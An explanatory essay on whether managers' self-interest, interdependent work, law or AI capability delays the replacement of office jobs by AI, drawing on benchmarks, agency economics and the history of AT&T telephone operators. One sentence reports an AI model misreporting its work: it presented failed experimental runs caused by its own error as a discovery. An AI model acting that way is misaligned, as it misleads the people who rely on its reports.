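# Will organizational politics slow the replacement of white-collar roles by AI?

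## What it would mean for AI to replace an office job

White-collar workers handle information, for example by keeping accounts, processing insurance claims, drafting contracts, writing software, or supervising people who do these things. AI systems can now do a growing part of this work, but economists, management scholars and AI forecasters disagree about how soon firms will employ fewer people because of it. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about who in a firm decides to eliminate a job, what those people know, and what they stand to gain or lose.

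Suppose a company has a 20-person accounts team that matches invoices to purchase orders, pays suppliers, reconciles bank statements, closes the books each month and answers questions from the rest of the company. If software now on sale could do half of this work, ten people would not necessarily lose their jobs, even eventually. The company might dismiss ten people, leave posts empty as people retire, or keep all 20 and close the books in three days instead of eight. It might buy the software and hardly use it. It might also dismiss ten people before checking that the software works, then rehire some of them.

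A white-collar role is an office position in a firm's staffing plan, not the person who fills it. A firm can eliminate a role while keeping the employee who held it, or hire someone new for the role after an employee leaves.

### From a capable tool to a smaller team

Five steps lie between a capable tool and a change that an economist could measure:

1. AI can do the task.
2. The firm adopts it.
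3. The work takes less of the employees' time.
4. Positions disappear.
5. Output or profit rises.

The first step is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. In the accounts team it is one half, and would be even if the company had never bought any AI. Adoption means that the firm regularly uses AI in its work, whether or not staff numbers change. Conversion is the share of the saved working time that the firm turns into fewer positions. Substitution, which is what people usually mean by AI replacing jobs, happens when AI does work that employees did and the firm employs fewer people for the same output.

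A hypothetical team of 20 people working 40 hours each has 800 hours of work a week, of which 400 are exposed. The company starts by using AI for invoice matching and bank reconciliation, which take up 200 of those hours. It leaves the rest alone because the month-end close runs on an old system that the AI cannot reach. People still spend 80 hours checking the AI's work and handling unusual cases, so the company saves 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. But those savings are spread across the team at six hours per person, and someone has to reassign the remaining work before the company can cut three positions. If it manages to cut one, conversion is one third, and the team has shrunk by one person in 20 even though half its work was exposed.

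Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the pollster Ipsos. Of the people whose jobs include maintaining records, which is a good part of an accounts team's work, only 25% used AI for it. Using AI did not always save time, either. Workers reported that 37% of tasks took less time when AI did part of the work, and 53% did when AI did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. One in five workers said that AI now did some task that used to go to a coworker or contractor, but Epoch AI warns that this does not necessarily mean anyone lost a job.

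The last step can also fail, because a company that cuts positions can lose the savings to the software vendor, or to its own customers through lower prices if every rival has bought the same tool. Activity can also rise faster than the value it produces. Researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now run AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for many more hours than before. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the company has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the science. Experiments per researcher did reach a record in August 2026, but the supply of computing power had also grown, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

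Only a share of what reaches each step continues to the next, so moderate losses at every step leave little at the end. Firms can also take the steps out of order, for example by cutting positions first and hoping that the AI can do the work.

### What AI could do in office work by late 2026

The example assumed that software could do half the team's work. The closest test of that assumption is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks. The tasks involved reconciling accounts, accruing expenses (booking a cost in the month it belongs to, regardless of when the bill arrives), posting transactions and producing reports. Each came with an accounting system and related spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4%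 of the criteria on average. No model got more than 21.5% of tasks right at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% right in all eight.

An assistant can be helpful at 56% if a bookkeeper checks its work line by line, but a system that posts to the ledger unsupervised every month needs to be much closer to the eight-out-of-eight standard. The test dates from July 2026 and Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the scores probably already understate what current models can do. An earlier benchmark, *FINCH* (2025), consists of 172 finance and accounting workflows from real companies. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of them, at an average of 16.8 minutes each. The two benchmarks use different tasks and marking, so their scores can't be compared to show a trend.

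Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work, giving six of them 11 tasks that included designing graphics, drafting short reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had roughly the context of a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt and no human help. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if a human had handed in any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit set too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models under test. Hong (2026) reports a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at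 real work?*, which included the newest models from both companies, and again none met the standard.

The remaining third may contain the hard part, as Hong and colleagues note, so 65% does not necessarily mean two thirds of the way to automation. But once a model is good enough at a task, that task can be automated all at once. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Similarly, an accounts team would probably find that the AI's reconciliations need too much correction for a long time and then, from one month to the next, that most of them no longer do.

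Whether AI can do an office job depends partly on the quality standard people choose. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. As of late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, meaning the work was usable without edits but only "minimally sufficient". Their chance of scoring a 9 never exceeded 50%, regardless of task length. A finance director who accepts a 7 and an accounts manager who insists on a 9 can disagree in good faith about whether the same output shows that AI can do the job.

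The richest data on agents in daily use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better choice of tasks may account for some of the gain. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

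OpenAI sells agents, its staff understand them, and its managers have every incentive to make them work. If unaided agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks there, much of the delay in an ordinary accounts department can be explained without office politics. OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. The answer shows how much they value the agents, but no one lost a job as a result.

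Estimates of how much laboratory scores overstate performance on the job are disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's in-house data with extrapolations from METR, an evaluation organization that measures how long the tasks a model can finish would take a human. The extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. One objection from critics is that some tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible, which would lower the in-house figure. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, a gap in this direction agrees with Epoch's results that models do best on well-defined tasks, which are more common in benchmarks than in offices.

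In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most actual jobs. An accounts team, for example, spends part of its week phoning suppliers who have not sent their paperwork.

### What it costs

Price is the factor that changes fastest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question; just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and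 the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

At the average rate of decline, a piece of work that needs $100 of computing today would need about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. None of the five benchmarks involves office work, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. Still, even if computing costs fell much more slowly, they would soon be a weak reason to keep a clerk on a routine task. The newest agents, however, are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is several times what a bookkeeper earns. The 80 hours of human checking in the example also do not get 13 times cheaper each year, so as computing costs fall, checking makes up a growing share of the price of a finished reconciliation.

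### Politics and the other causes of delay

Organizational politics means people inside a firm using influence, information or delay to protect their own position, budget or staff. The accounts manager in the example knows which reconciliations the AI gets right, and the finance director mostly does not. Without lying, the manager can describe the trial's failures in detail and barely mention its successes, ask for another quarter of testing, or find new duties to fill the saved hours before anyone counts them. Politics can also speed up job cuts, as when a director who has promised the board savings from AI removes positions that the team still needs.

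At least three other things can delay replacement, even in a firm without politics. The AI may not be good enough, as the bookkeeping scores suggest it often was not in mid-2026. The work may be hard to reorganize: supplier records are in four formats, the month-end close depends on one person's memory, and the six hours saved from each employee do not eliminate a job until someone redesigns the jobs. The law can also cause delay. Many European countries require employers to consult workers' representatives before large dismissals and to pay compensation afterward, whereas most American employers can dismiss staff with little notice. Liability can slow replacement too, because the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports and may want a person to answer for each number.

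These causes of delay look alike from outside, because in each case the firm has the software and still employs the 20 people. They differ in what would end the delay. If the obstacle is capability, a better model removes it, and firms with quite different managers should replace workers at about the same time. If the obstacle is reorganization, the firm can remove it by spending money and effort on data and procedures, but until then the delay would persist even if nobody stood to lose by the change. If the obstacle is legal, the delay should vary between countries among firms that use the same software. If the obstacle is political, the delay should vary with who decides and what that person stands to lose. Given the same AI and the same work, a manager whose standing depends on the size of the team should act differently from one with a share in the profits.

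Political and technical causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because a manager who wants to keep staff will seldom say so. The manager can naturally say instead that the AI isn't reliable enough, and in late 2026 that was often true. So even where it is easy to suspect politics, its effect is hard to measure.

### Four views

One view is that managers will delay replacement to protect their staff numbers, since their pay and standing tend to grow with the size of their teams. A second is that the delay will be long because office work is interdependent, so a firm cannot hand it to AI piece by piece without rebuilding the whole. A third is that competition and top executives will force the cuts whatever middle managers prefer. A fourth is that firms will copy one another and cut jobs too early, before AI can do the work.

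Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do managers who could run their teams with fewer people hold AI back, and does it matter that they know more about it than their superiors do? If AI saves each of 20 employees six hours a week, can a company cut three positions within a year, or must it first spend a decade reorganizing its work? How quickly do rivals and shareholders punish a firm that keeps its staff? And when a firm cites AI as the reason for job cuts, has AI taken over the work?

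## The view that managers will protect their staff numbers

The owners of a large company cannot run it themselves, so they hire managers, who hire other managers. This creates what economists call an agency problem, in which an agent acts for a principal but has their own interests and knows things the principal cannot easily check. An owner who could see everything would cut a post as soon as AI made it redundant. The manager of a 20-person accounts team might prefer to keep it, because 20 people bring a bigger budget, some spare capacity at month-end and a better case for promotion. The manager gets most of these benefits even though the owner pays the surplus salaries.

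Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School apply this idea to AI in a February 2026 working paper, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager’s AI Dilemma*. They consider technologies that improve a firm's results but weaken the person who has to approve them. That person may go from making decisions to monitoring them, lose decisions to an algorithm or a central analytics team, or lose influence over people and budgets. For example, a procurement manager might delay a tool that demonstrably cuts costs because it centralizes decisions the manager used to make. The paper offers a framework and does not measure how often this happens, though economists have long suspected managers of protecting their own positions.

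### Williamson, Niskanen and Jensen

In 1963 and 1964 the economist Oliver Williamson dropped the usual assumption that managers maximize profit. In his model, managers maximize their own satisfaction, provided the firm earns enough profit to satisfy shareholders. They like some expenses for their own sake, staff above all, which Williamson (1972) calls "expense preference". *Fat* (Caves and Krepps 1993), a study of surplus office staff in American manufacturing, describes two ways this preference enlarges an office. Assistants make an executive's job easier and more pleasant, and executives who enjoy making large decisions need people to evaluate and carry out those decisions.

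A profit-maximizing firm would employ as many clerks after a fixed charge, such as a fine, as before, because the charge is the same whatever the firm does. In Williamson's theory, managers would cut staff because they could no longer afford everyone they like to employ. If such managers are typical, a profitable firm will keep many of the people AI makes redundant until its profits come under pressure.

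Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, studied government departments, or bureaus. A bureau offers a year's work for a year's budget rather than selling its output by the unit, and its funders can only accept or reject the whole offer. Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it, but that the budget must at least cover the lowest possible cost of the work.

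In his numerical example, an additional unit of output is worth 200 to the public at first, and that value falls by 1 with each unit produced. The average cost of a unit is 75 plus a quarter of the number of units. Competing firms would stop at 100 units, where the value of another unit equals its cost. The bureau wastes nothing on each unit, but it produces far too many. It stops at 166.7 units and a budget of 19,444, where total cost equals total value.

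Suppose AI lowers the 75 to 50. Under Niskanen's equations, the bureau expands to 200 units and its budget rises to 20,000, with no money to spare. If AI lowers the figure to 25, output and budget stay at those levels because a 201st unit would be worth nothing. The work now costs only 15,000, so a quarter of the budget is surplus, and the bureau has no reason to find the surplus or report it. The first savings from AI therefore go into more output and the later ones into slack, and the bureau doesn't ask for less money at either stage.

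Caves and Krepps note that Niskanen thought the same reasoning applied to any part of a company funded from a central budget instead of its own revenue, as most accounts departments are. Departments can also make work for each other. For example, one invents a new report and another hires people to supply the figures. With AI, the accounts team could produce twice as many reports with the same 20 people. But the take-it-or-leave-it offer is less plausible inside a company, where a finance director can ask for half the reports at a lower price or get a quote from an outside supplier. Niskanen expected a bureau with strong competitors to be relatively efficient.

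Michael Jensen described the same problem among chief executives in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is the money left after a firm has funded every project that is worth its cost. Shareholders want this money, but Jensen argued that chief executives tend to spend it on growth, because running a larger firm brings more power and usually more pay. He expected the most waste in firms with plenty of cash and few good investments, and the least in firms with heavy debts, whose managers have to pay the cash to lenders. Apart from debt, the main check he saw was the threat of a takeover. In a firm whose chief executive puts growth first, the accounts manager doesn't need to hide anything, because nobody above wants the cuts either.

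### Who knows which jobs are redundant

A chief executive who wants staff cuts may still not get them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A finance director can overrule the accounts manager at any time, but one who knows little about the work will usually approve what the manager proposes, for fear of choosing something worse.

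In their model, both people try to learn which of several projects is best. The director succeeds with probability *E* and the manager with probability *e*. An informed director picks her own favorite, worth *B* to her. If only the manager is informed, he proposes his favorite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* measures how well their interests agree. She accepts it, since something is better than nothing. Before she counts the cost of her own time, the director can expect

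*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A director who oversees a dozen departments might have an *E* of 0.2, while *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.4. She would then make the real decision 20% of the time and the manager would make it 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither would know enough to act. She would get 49% of what a fully informed director would. If she studied the department until *E* reached 0.6, she would get 74%, as long as the manager worked as hard as before. But a manager who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. If *e* fell to 0.5 as a result, she would get 68%. That is still an improvement, but having 11 other departments to oversee limits the time she can spend studying this one.

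Aghion and Tirole also find that a manager's real authority grows when decisions are urgent or when several superiors share oversight. If a manager and a director want sufficiently different things, the manager may tell the director less because the director has the power to act on the information. That gives the accounts manager a reason to play down the AI's successes.

Managers are safe in this model because an uninformed director would rather do nothing than choose blindly. Staff cuts may not fit that assumption. A chief executive who doesn't know which eight people are redundant can still order every department to shrink by 10% and leave the choice to its manager, who knows which jobs are surplus. The firm loses some useful work but saves the salaries. Real authority therefore gives the accounts manager much more power over which posts are cut than over whether any are cut.

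### Whether staff numbers pay

All this assumes that managers gain from having more staff. Lip-Bu Tan, then the new chief executive of the chip maker Intel, described such a case in *Our Path Forward* (Tan, 2025), an April 2025 memo to all employees. He wrote that he had been surprised to learn that team size had been the most important performance measure for many Intel managers in recent years. He promised to end this and announced job cuts in the same memo. But he gave no figures, and a new chief executive about to cut jobs has a reason to call the staffing he inherited bloated.

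Job-evaluation schemes, which set salaries by scoring the job rather than the person doing it, may create the same incentive. In O'Reilly's *Pay for Empire*, a critic of the widely used Hay system complains that it takes account of direct reports, budget and authority, which are "measures of empire, not contribution". But the scores sort jobs into grades, so a larger team raises a manager's pay mainly when it moves the job into the next grade.

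*Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations* (Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás, 2002) has better numbers, based on 9,694 managers at 669 Spanish firms between 1990 and 1992. Across all ranks, the elasticity of pay to the number of subordinates was between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on the department, so a manager with 10% more subordinates earned a little under 2% more. Most of that was due to rank. Among managers of the same rank, after allowing for differences between firms, the elasticity was only about 0.05. Two American studies from 1990 had put it at about 0.005.

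For a manager whose team shrinks from 20 to 12, an elasticity of 0.05 would mean a 2.5% loss of pay, and one of 0.005 a loss of about 0.3%. Neither seems large enough for a manager to resist the cuts strongly. The pay differences between ranks are much larger. In the finance departments of these firms, the top rank earned about 59% more than the second, which earned about 22% more than the third. If a large team helps a manager get promoted, it is valuable for that reason, even if the 20th subordinate adds almost nothing to this year's salary.

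These comparisons are between different people, so they don't show what happens to one manager's pay when that manager loses eight staff. Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás think firms mostly give the bigger jobs to abler managers. Education, age and time in the job could account for about half of the pay differences that rank explained. If they are right, a manager's pay need not fall when the team shrinks, because the manager is no less able than before.

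The case for empire building looks stronger in the public sector. In a New Zealand study, *Are bureaucrats really paid like bureaucrats?*, Boyle and Raddemaker (2016) found that senior public servants earned more for expanding their organizations. Earlier research had found that corporate executives' pay depended heavily on performance. Boyle and Raddemaker could not rule out that larger organizations are harder to run and their heads deserve higher pay, but they judged empire building the more likely explanation.

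### A manager considers giving up eight positions

In an invented but plausible example, AI would let 12 of the accounts manager's staff do the work of 20. Each position costs the company $70,000 a year and the AI costs $100,000 a year, so if the manager cut the other eight positions, the company would save $460,000 a year, or $2.3 million over five years.

The manager earns $100,000, so a 2.5% pay cut would cost $12,500 over five years. The manager also has a 25% chance of a promotion worth $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over the same period. If the company favors people who run large teams, the smaller team might reduce that chance to 10%, an expected loss of $30,000. If it favors people who save money, the chance might rise to 40%.

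| What the company rewards | Manager's expected gain or loss over five years |
|---|---|
| Large teams, with no bonus | −$42,500 |
| Large teams, with a bonus of 5% of the first year's savings | −$19,500 |
| Large teams, with a bonus of 10% of the first year's savings | +$3,500 |
| Savings, through promotion only | +$17,500 |

The company could reverse the manager's decision by changing its rules to compensate the manager in full, which would take less than 2% of what the company stands to gain. The compensation would have to be higher if the manager's own job were at risk, for instance because a team of 12 could merge with another. A one-in-five chance of losing five years' salary adds $100,000 to the manager's expected loss, but even then full compensation would take about 6% of the company's gain.

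The manager's decision also depends on what the finance director can find out. Without a bonus, if there is a 30% chance that the director discovers the eight positions anyway and cuts them, the manager does better to stay silent unless the penalty for concealment is equivalent to losing more than about $99,000. If the chance is 70%, a penalty of $18,000 is enough to make disclosure the better choice. An outside audit or a log of how employees use the AI could therefore encourage disclosure as much as a bonus would, by making discovery more likely.

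Even at such a low price, firms may find it hard to buy the manager's consent, because someone has to know how many people the team needed in the first place. Managers who expect a bonus for cuts can hire first and cut later, or cut people whose absence nobody will notice until after the bonus arrives. The calculation also omits how unpleasant it is to dismiss eight colleagues, and finding out how real managers weigh any of this takes experiments. Still, anyone who holds the strong version of the view, that self-interest blocks cuts for decades, has to explain why owners with millions at stake would never find a way to share a few percent of it with managers.

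### How many office jobs are already pointless

In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that firms already employ large numbers of people with nothing useful to do. If he is right, AI is less likely to empty offices quickly. He defined a bullshit job as one that even the person doing it cannot justify, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. One of his categories, "flunkies", describes empire building from the subordinate's point of view, since a flunky's function is to make a superior look important. Graeber relied on testimony from people who wrote to him and on a 2015 British poll in which 37% of workers said that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

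Larger surveys with different questions have produced much lower figures. Soffia, Wood and Burchell, in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2021), used a survey of working conditions across the European Union. In 2015, 4.8% of employees said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from 7.8% in 2005. Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), analyzed answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8% considered their job socially useless and another 17% had doubts. Walo's *'Bullshit' After All?* (2023) gives Graeber more support, with a figure of 19% for the United States and higher rates in finance and sales.

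The surveys are good evidence that Graeber exaggerated how many people find their work pointless, but weaker evidence about how many people a firm could do without. A telemarketer may think the job is worthless to society and still make money for the firm, and a clerk may feel useful every day in a team that could manage with half its members.

Investors have a more direct interest in that number. Caves and Krepps studied how share prices reacted to 513 announcements of job cuts by American companies between 1987 and 1991. On average, the company lost 1.65% of its value over three days, presumably because job cuts tend to be a sign that business is bad. The loss was only 0.73% when the cuts included white-collar staff, compared with 2.03% when they did not. They estimated that in companies with high overheads, white-collar layoffs affecting between about 2% and 21% of the workforce raised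 the share price.

So investors apparently believed that some large companies had more office staff than they needed. Those investors could have been wrong, and Caves and Krepps admit they cannot rule out that the firms were already maximizing profit.

### When a firm keeps redundant managers on purpose

A firm may have a good reason to keep a job that involves no work. Hvide and Zhang (2021), in *Too big to succeed?*, describe a cost-minimizing firm that still employs managers it does not need, because the prospect of such a job makes junior employees work harder.

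Their firm needs two workers and one manager at a time. People work for three periods, as young, middle-aged and then old employees. In each period the two workers compete, and the one who produces more becomes a manager in the next. The firm cannot pay for effort directly because it can only observe who came out ahead. A worker will therefore make the effort only if

Δ*p* × *W* ≥ *ψ*,

where *W* is the value of promotion, Δ*p* is how much the effort improves the chance of winning it, and *ψ* is the cost of the effort to the worker. If luck has a large part in who wins, Δ*p* is small and the prize has to be big.

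A young worker who loses can try again in the next period, so the firm must offer a larger prize to make that worker try hard now. In Hvide and Zhang's example, the young need a prize of $1,000 and the middle-aged $500. The firm pays all managers of equal seniority the same. If managers serve for one period, it has to pay every winner $1,000. If they serve for up to two periods at $500 each, a young winner still collects $1,000, but a middle-aged winner retires after one period with $500. If each group wins half the time, the average cost is $750. This saves $250 per promotion, but the firm sometimes has two managers and only enough work for one.

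Owners would be better off without an empire builder's surplus staff. If new owners dismissed Hvide and Zhang's spare manager, they would save a salary but lose some of the young workers' effort, and might end up worse off. An outsider who looked only at the staffing plan could not tell the two cases apart.

The result depends on delicate conditions. The firm would not need the spare manager if it could pay newly promoted managers according to age, but this would offend many employees and could break American law on age discrimination. Employees must also believe that the firm will promote the better performer. If a young worker wins, the firm has to keep a manager who costs more than they produce, so it has an incentive to promote the middle-aged worker whatever the results. If employees expect it to do so, the scheme fails and the firm no longer profits from keeping surplus managers for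 this purpose. It may still keep one who is learning the job, if experience makes managers productive enough.

Hvide and Zhang's main real-world example is Tesco, a British supermarket chain with more than 400,000 employees. Its stores had "people managers" and "compliance managers", who ranked below the store manager and did much of the same work. These posts gave shop staff a promotion to aim for, and Tesco kept them for years despite the overlap. In 2018, apparently because competition had reduced demand, it abolished them to improve efficiency and make managers' responsibilities clearer.

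Grimshaw and colleagues, whose 2002 study Hvide and Zhang cite, studied the effects of similar cuts at four large British employers. In more than 100 interviews, employees described damage to morale and incentives. At one bank, 40% of respondents to a staff survey said the lack of opportunities to progress was the worst thing about working there, and the bank later set out to rebuild a career ladder. Such reversals seem to be uncommon, though. Littler and colleagues surveyed firms in three countries and found that about 10% had restored layers of management. Either the chance of promotion into most of the lost layers had not motivated people enough to justify what those layers cost, or the firms found cheaper ways to motivate them.

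If AI removes junior jobs, surplus management posts will motivate fewer people, and the firm will eventually want fewer managers. But current managers received their posts partly as a delayed reward for their work as juniors. If the firm dismisses them, its remaining juniors will learn not to trust its promises. It may do better to leave posts empty as managers retire, which from outside would look just like managers protecting one another.

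If AI takes over the managers' work first, junior employees lose the promotions they were working for. The firm can raise their pay, or it can rely more on dismissing those who are not promoted, as the firm in Hvide and Zhang's model does when it can no longer motivate young workers with the prospect of a long period in management. If the firm relies on dismissals, more juniors would lose their jobs even though AI could not do their work.

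## The view that interdependent work, not politics, causes the delay

A manager who doesn't want to protect anyone might still keep all 20 people in the accounts team. Purchasing asks them which suppliers are waiting for payment, the auditors rely on their records, and the sales staff depend on the one clerk who remembers why a certain customer gets 60 days to pay. If AI takes over part of the team's work, all these arrangements have to change too, and until they do, the firm may be better off keeping the team as it is. The best evidence for this view comes from a company that took most of a century to automate its largest job, even though it wanted to and could afford to.

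### The Bell System's telephone operators

Early telephones had no dials, so a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T and its regional companies, together called the Bell System, ran most American telephones this way. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators.

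Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why it took almost 90 years to automate a single task, connecting telephone calls. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. 32% of its telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

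For much of the first 30 years, the machine was not good enough. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. The equipment did not match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began to recommend it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%.

But a good switch was not much use by itself, because the company had built nearly everything else around operators. The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the ticket for the customer's bill. She helped callers who had the wrong number or needed the police. Even telephone numbers depended on her. In large cities, a number consisted of the name of an exchange (the local office where the lines met) and four digits. Callers spoke the name aloud, but they couldn't enter it on a dial that had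 only digits. AT&T eventually assigned letters to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this change.

AT&T also needed new handsets and directories, different ways to handle billing and emergencies, and switchboards that could connect dial exchanges to manual ones. Some exchanges needed a new building. Customers had to learn to dial, so the company ran newspaper and radio announcements and gave demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's work. Costs shifted from wages to equipment, which affected the prices that regulators had to approve. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a companion study of the operators, reports that an exchange typically needed two to three years of preparation for a final changeover that took a few minutes.

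### How automating one task can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross express the problem in a small model. A firm has several activities, such as billing and customer service, and each combines a task of its own with one task common to them all, in this case switching. The unit cost of an activity, in simplified notation, is

1 − ½*α*(*s* + *t*) − *βm*.

Here *s* is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if not, and *t* is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The variable *m* is 1 if both tasks are manual or both are automated. *α* is what the firm saves by automating both tasks, and *β* is what it saves when the two match.

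Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. An activity costs 0.85 when everything is manual. Automating switching alone raises the cost to 0.90, so the firm wouldn't do it even if the machine were free. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but a firm with ten activities must then pay for 11 conversions instead of one. If it can't justify that expense, it automates nothing. Automating switching alone can save money only if ½*α* is greater than *β*.

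The model assumes that mismatched tasks are costly, so it isn't evidence that they were costly at AT&T. The evidence is the many things AT&T had to redesign.

### Obstacles that AT&T did not face

AT&T is a good test case because most of the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. It had access to capital and enough scale to spread the cost of development. It made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could exploit its dependence. Its engineers had studied automatic switching almost continuously since 1907, and it had a powerful head office. A shortage of workers doesn't explain the timing, since cities where more young women had jobs did not switch sooner.

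A lack of competition may also have slowed AT&T, which was a regulated monopoly, though Feigenbaum and Gross admit that they can't settle how much faster it would have moved with strong competitors. Regulators let it earn a return on its capital, however, which if anything rewarded it for buying machines, and its reliance on operators was limiting the growth it wanted. State-owned telephone services were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the same change took from 1912 to 1991.

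Their argument that management was not an obstacle is weaker. Head office could recommend dial service, but regional managers decided whether and when to switch each exchange, and many doubted that dial was reliable or would save money. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, head office had formal authority, but the regional managers had much of the real authority. Their doubts may have been honest, but the archives don't rule out that some liked having a large staff.

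### Why the last 60 years had more to do with small towns

After AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, it needed six decades to finish the work. The Depression and the Second World War interrupted it, but too briefly to explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the delay to the size of towns.

A telephone exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000, and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. In large cities, a call had to pass through more operators, and each had to learn more positions on the switchboard. If costs rise in proportion to the number of possible connections, a city ten times as large as another saves about 100 times as much by automating. That estimate is probably too high, because American telephone companies employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and only 12.0 in 1917, before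 AT&T had any dial exchanges. Large cities still clearly had more to gain from automating.

The largest cities also adopted dial service first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. More than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas, which left many small exchanges still to convert.

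If empire building had caused the delay, the largest exchanges would have held out longest, because their managers had the most staff to lose. They did not, so either those managers did not resist or their resistance mattered less than the savings.

Ninety years is a poor estimate of how long interdependence alone can delay automation by AI, because roughly the first third of that delay came from both an immature machine and the work of redesigning a business around it, and the rest came largely from small markets. A small office can rent the same AI as a large one without installing its own switching equipment. But it still has to redesign its work, which costs nearly as much for a team of five as for a team of 50, while the savings are a tenth as large.

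### What happened to the staff

Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after they switched to automatic dialing, using census records from 1910 to 1940. They say the number of telephone operators fell by nearly 50%, although their main estimate, converted from logarithms, is closer to 36%. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These jobs were harder, and the operators who did them were on average a year and a half older.

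Other groups grew from a small base. Exchanges employed more clerks to do work that operators had done on the side, more electrical engineers and mechanics, and more managers and inspectors. Since the total workforce shrank, the number of workers per manager fell by about 13 (the sample average was 22). One supervisor could watch a whole row of operators doing the same thing, but the remaining work was more varied. So automation at AT&T didn't threaten managers' jobs, at least as a group, but it left the typical manager with a much smaller team.

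Turnover among telephone operators was as high as 40% a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring two years before the changeover would have had 36% of its operators left by then, without dismissing anyone. But exchanges needed people at the switchboard until the changeover, so they used temporary operators in the final months.

Despite high turnover, the switch to dial hurt women who had made a career of the job. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who changed their names at marriage. Those whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Among those over 25, the share working at all was about 7 points lower. Operators who kept working tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected.

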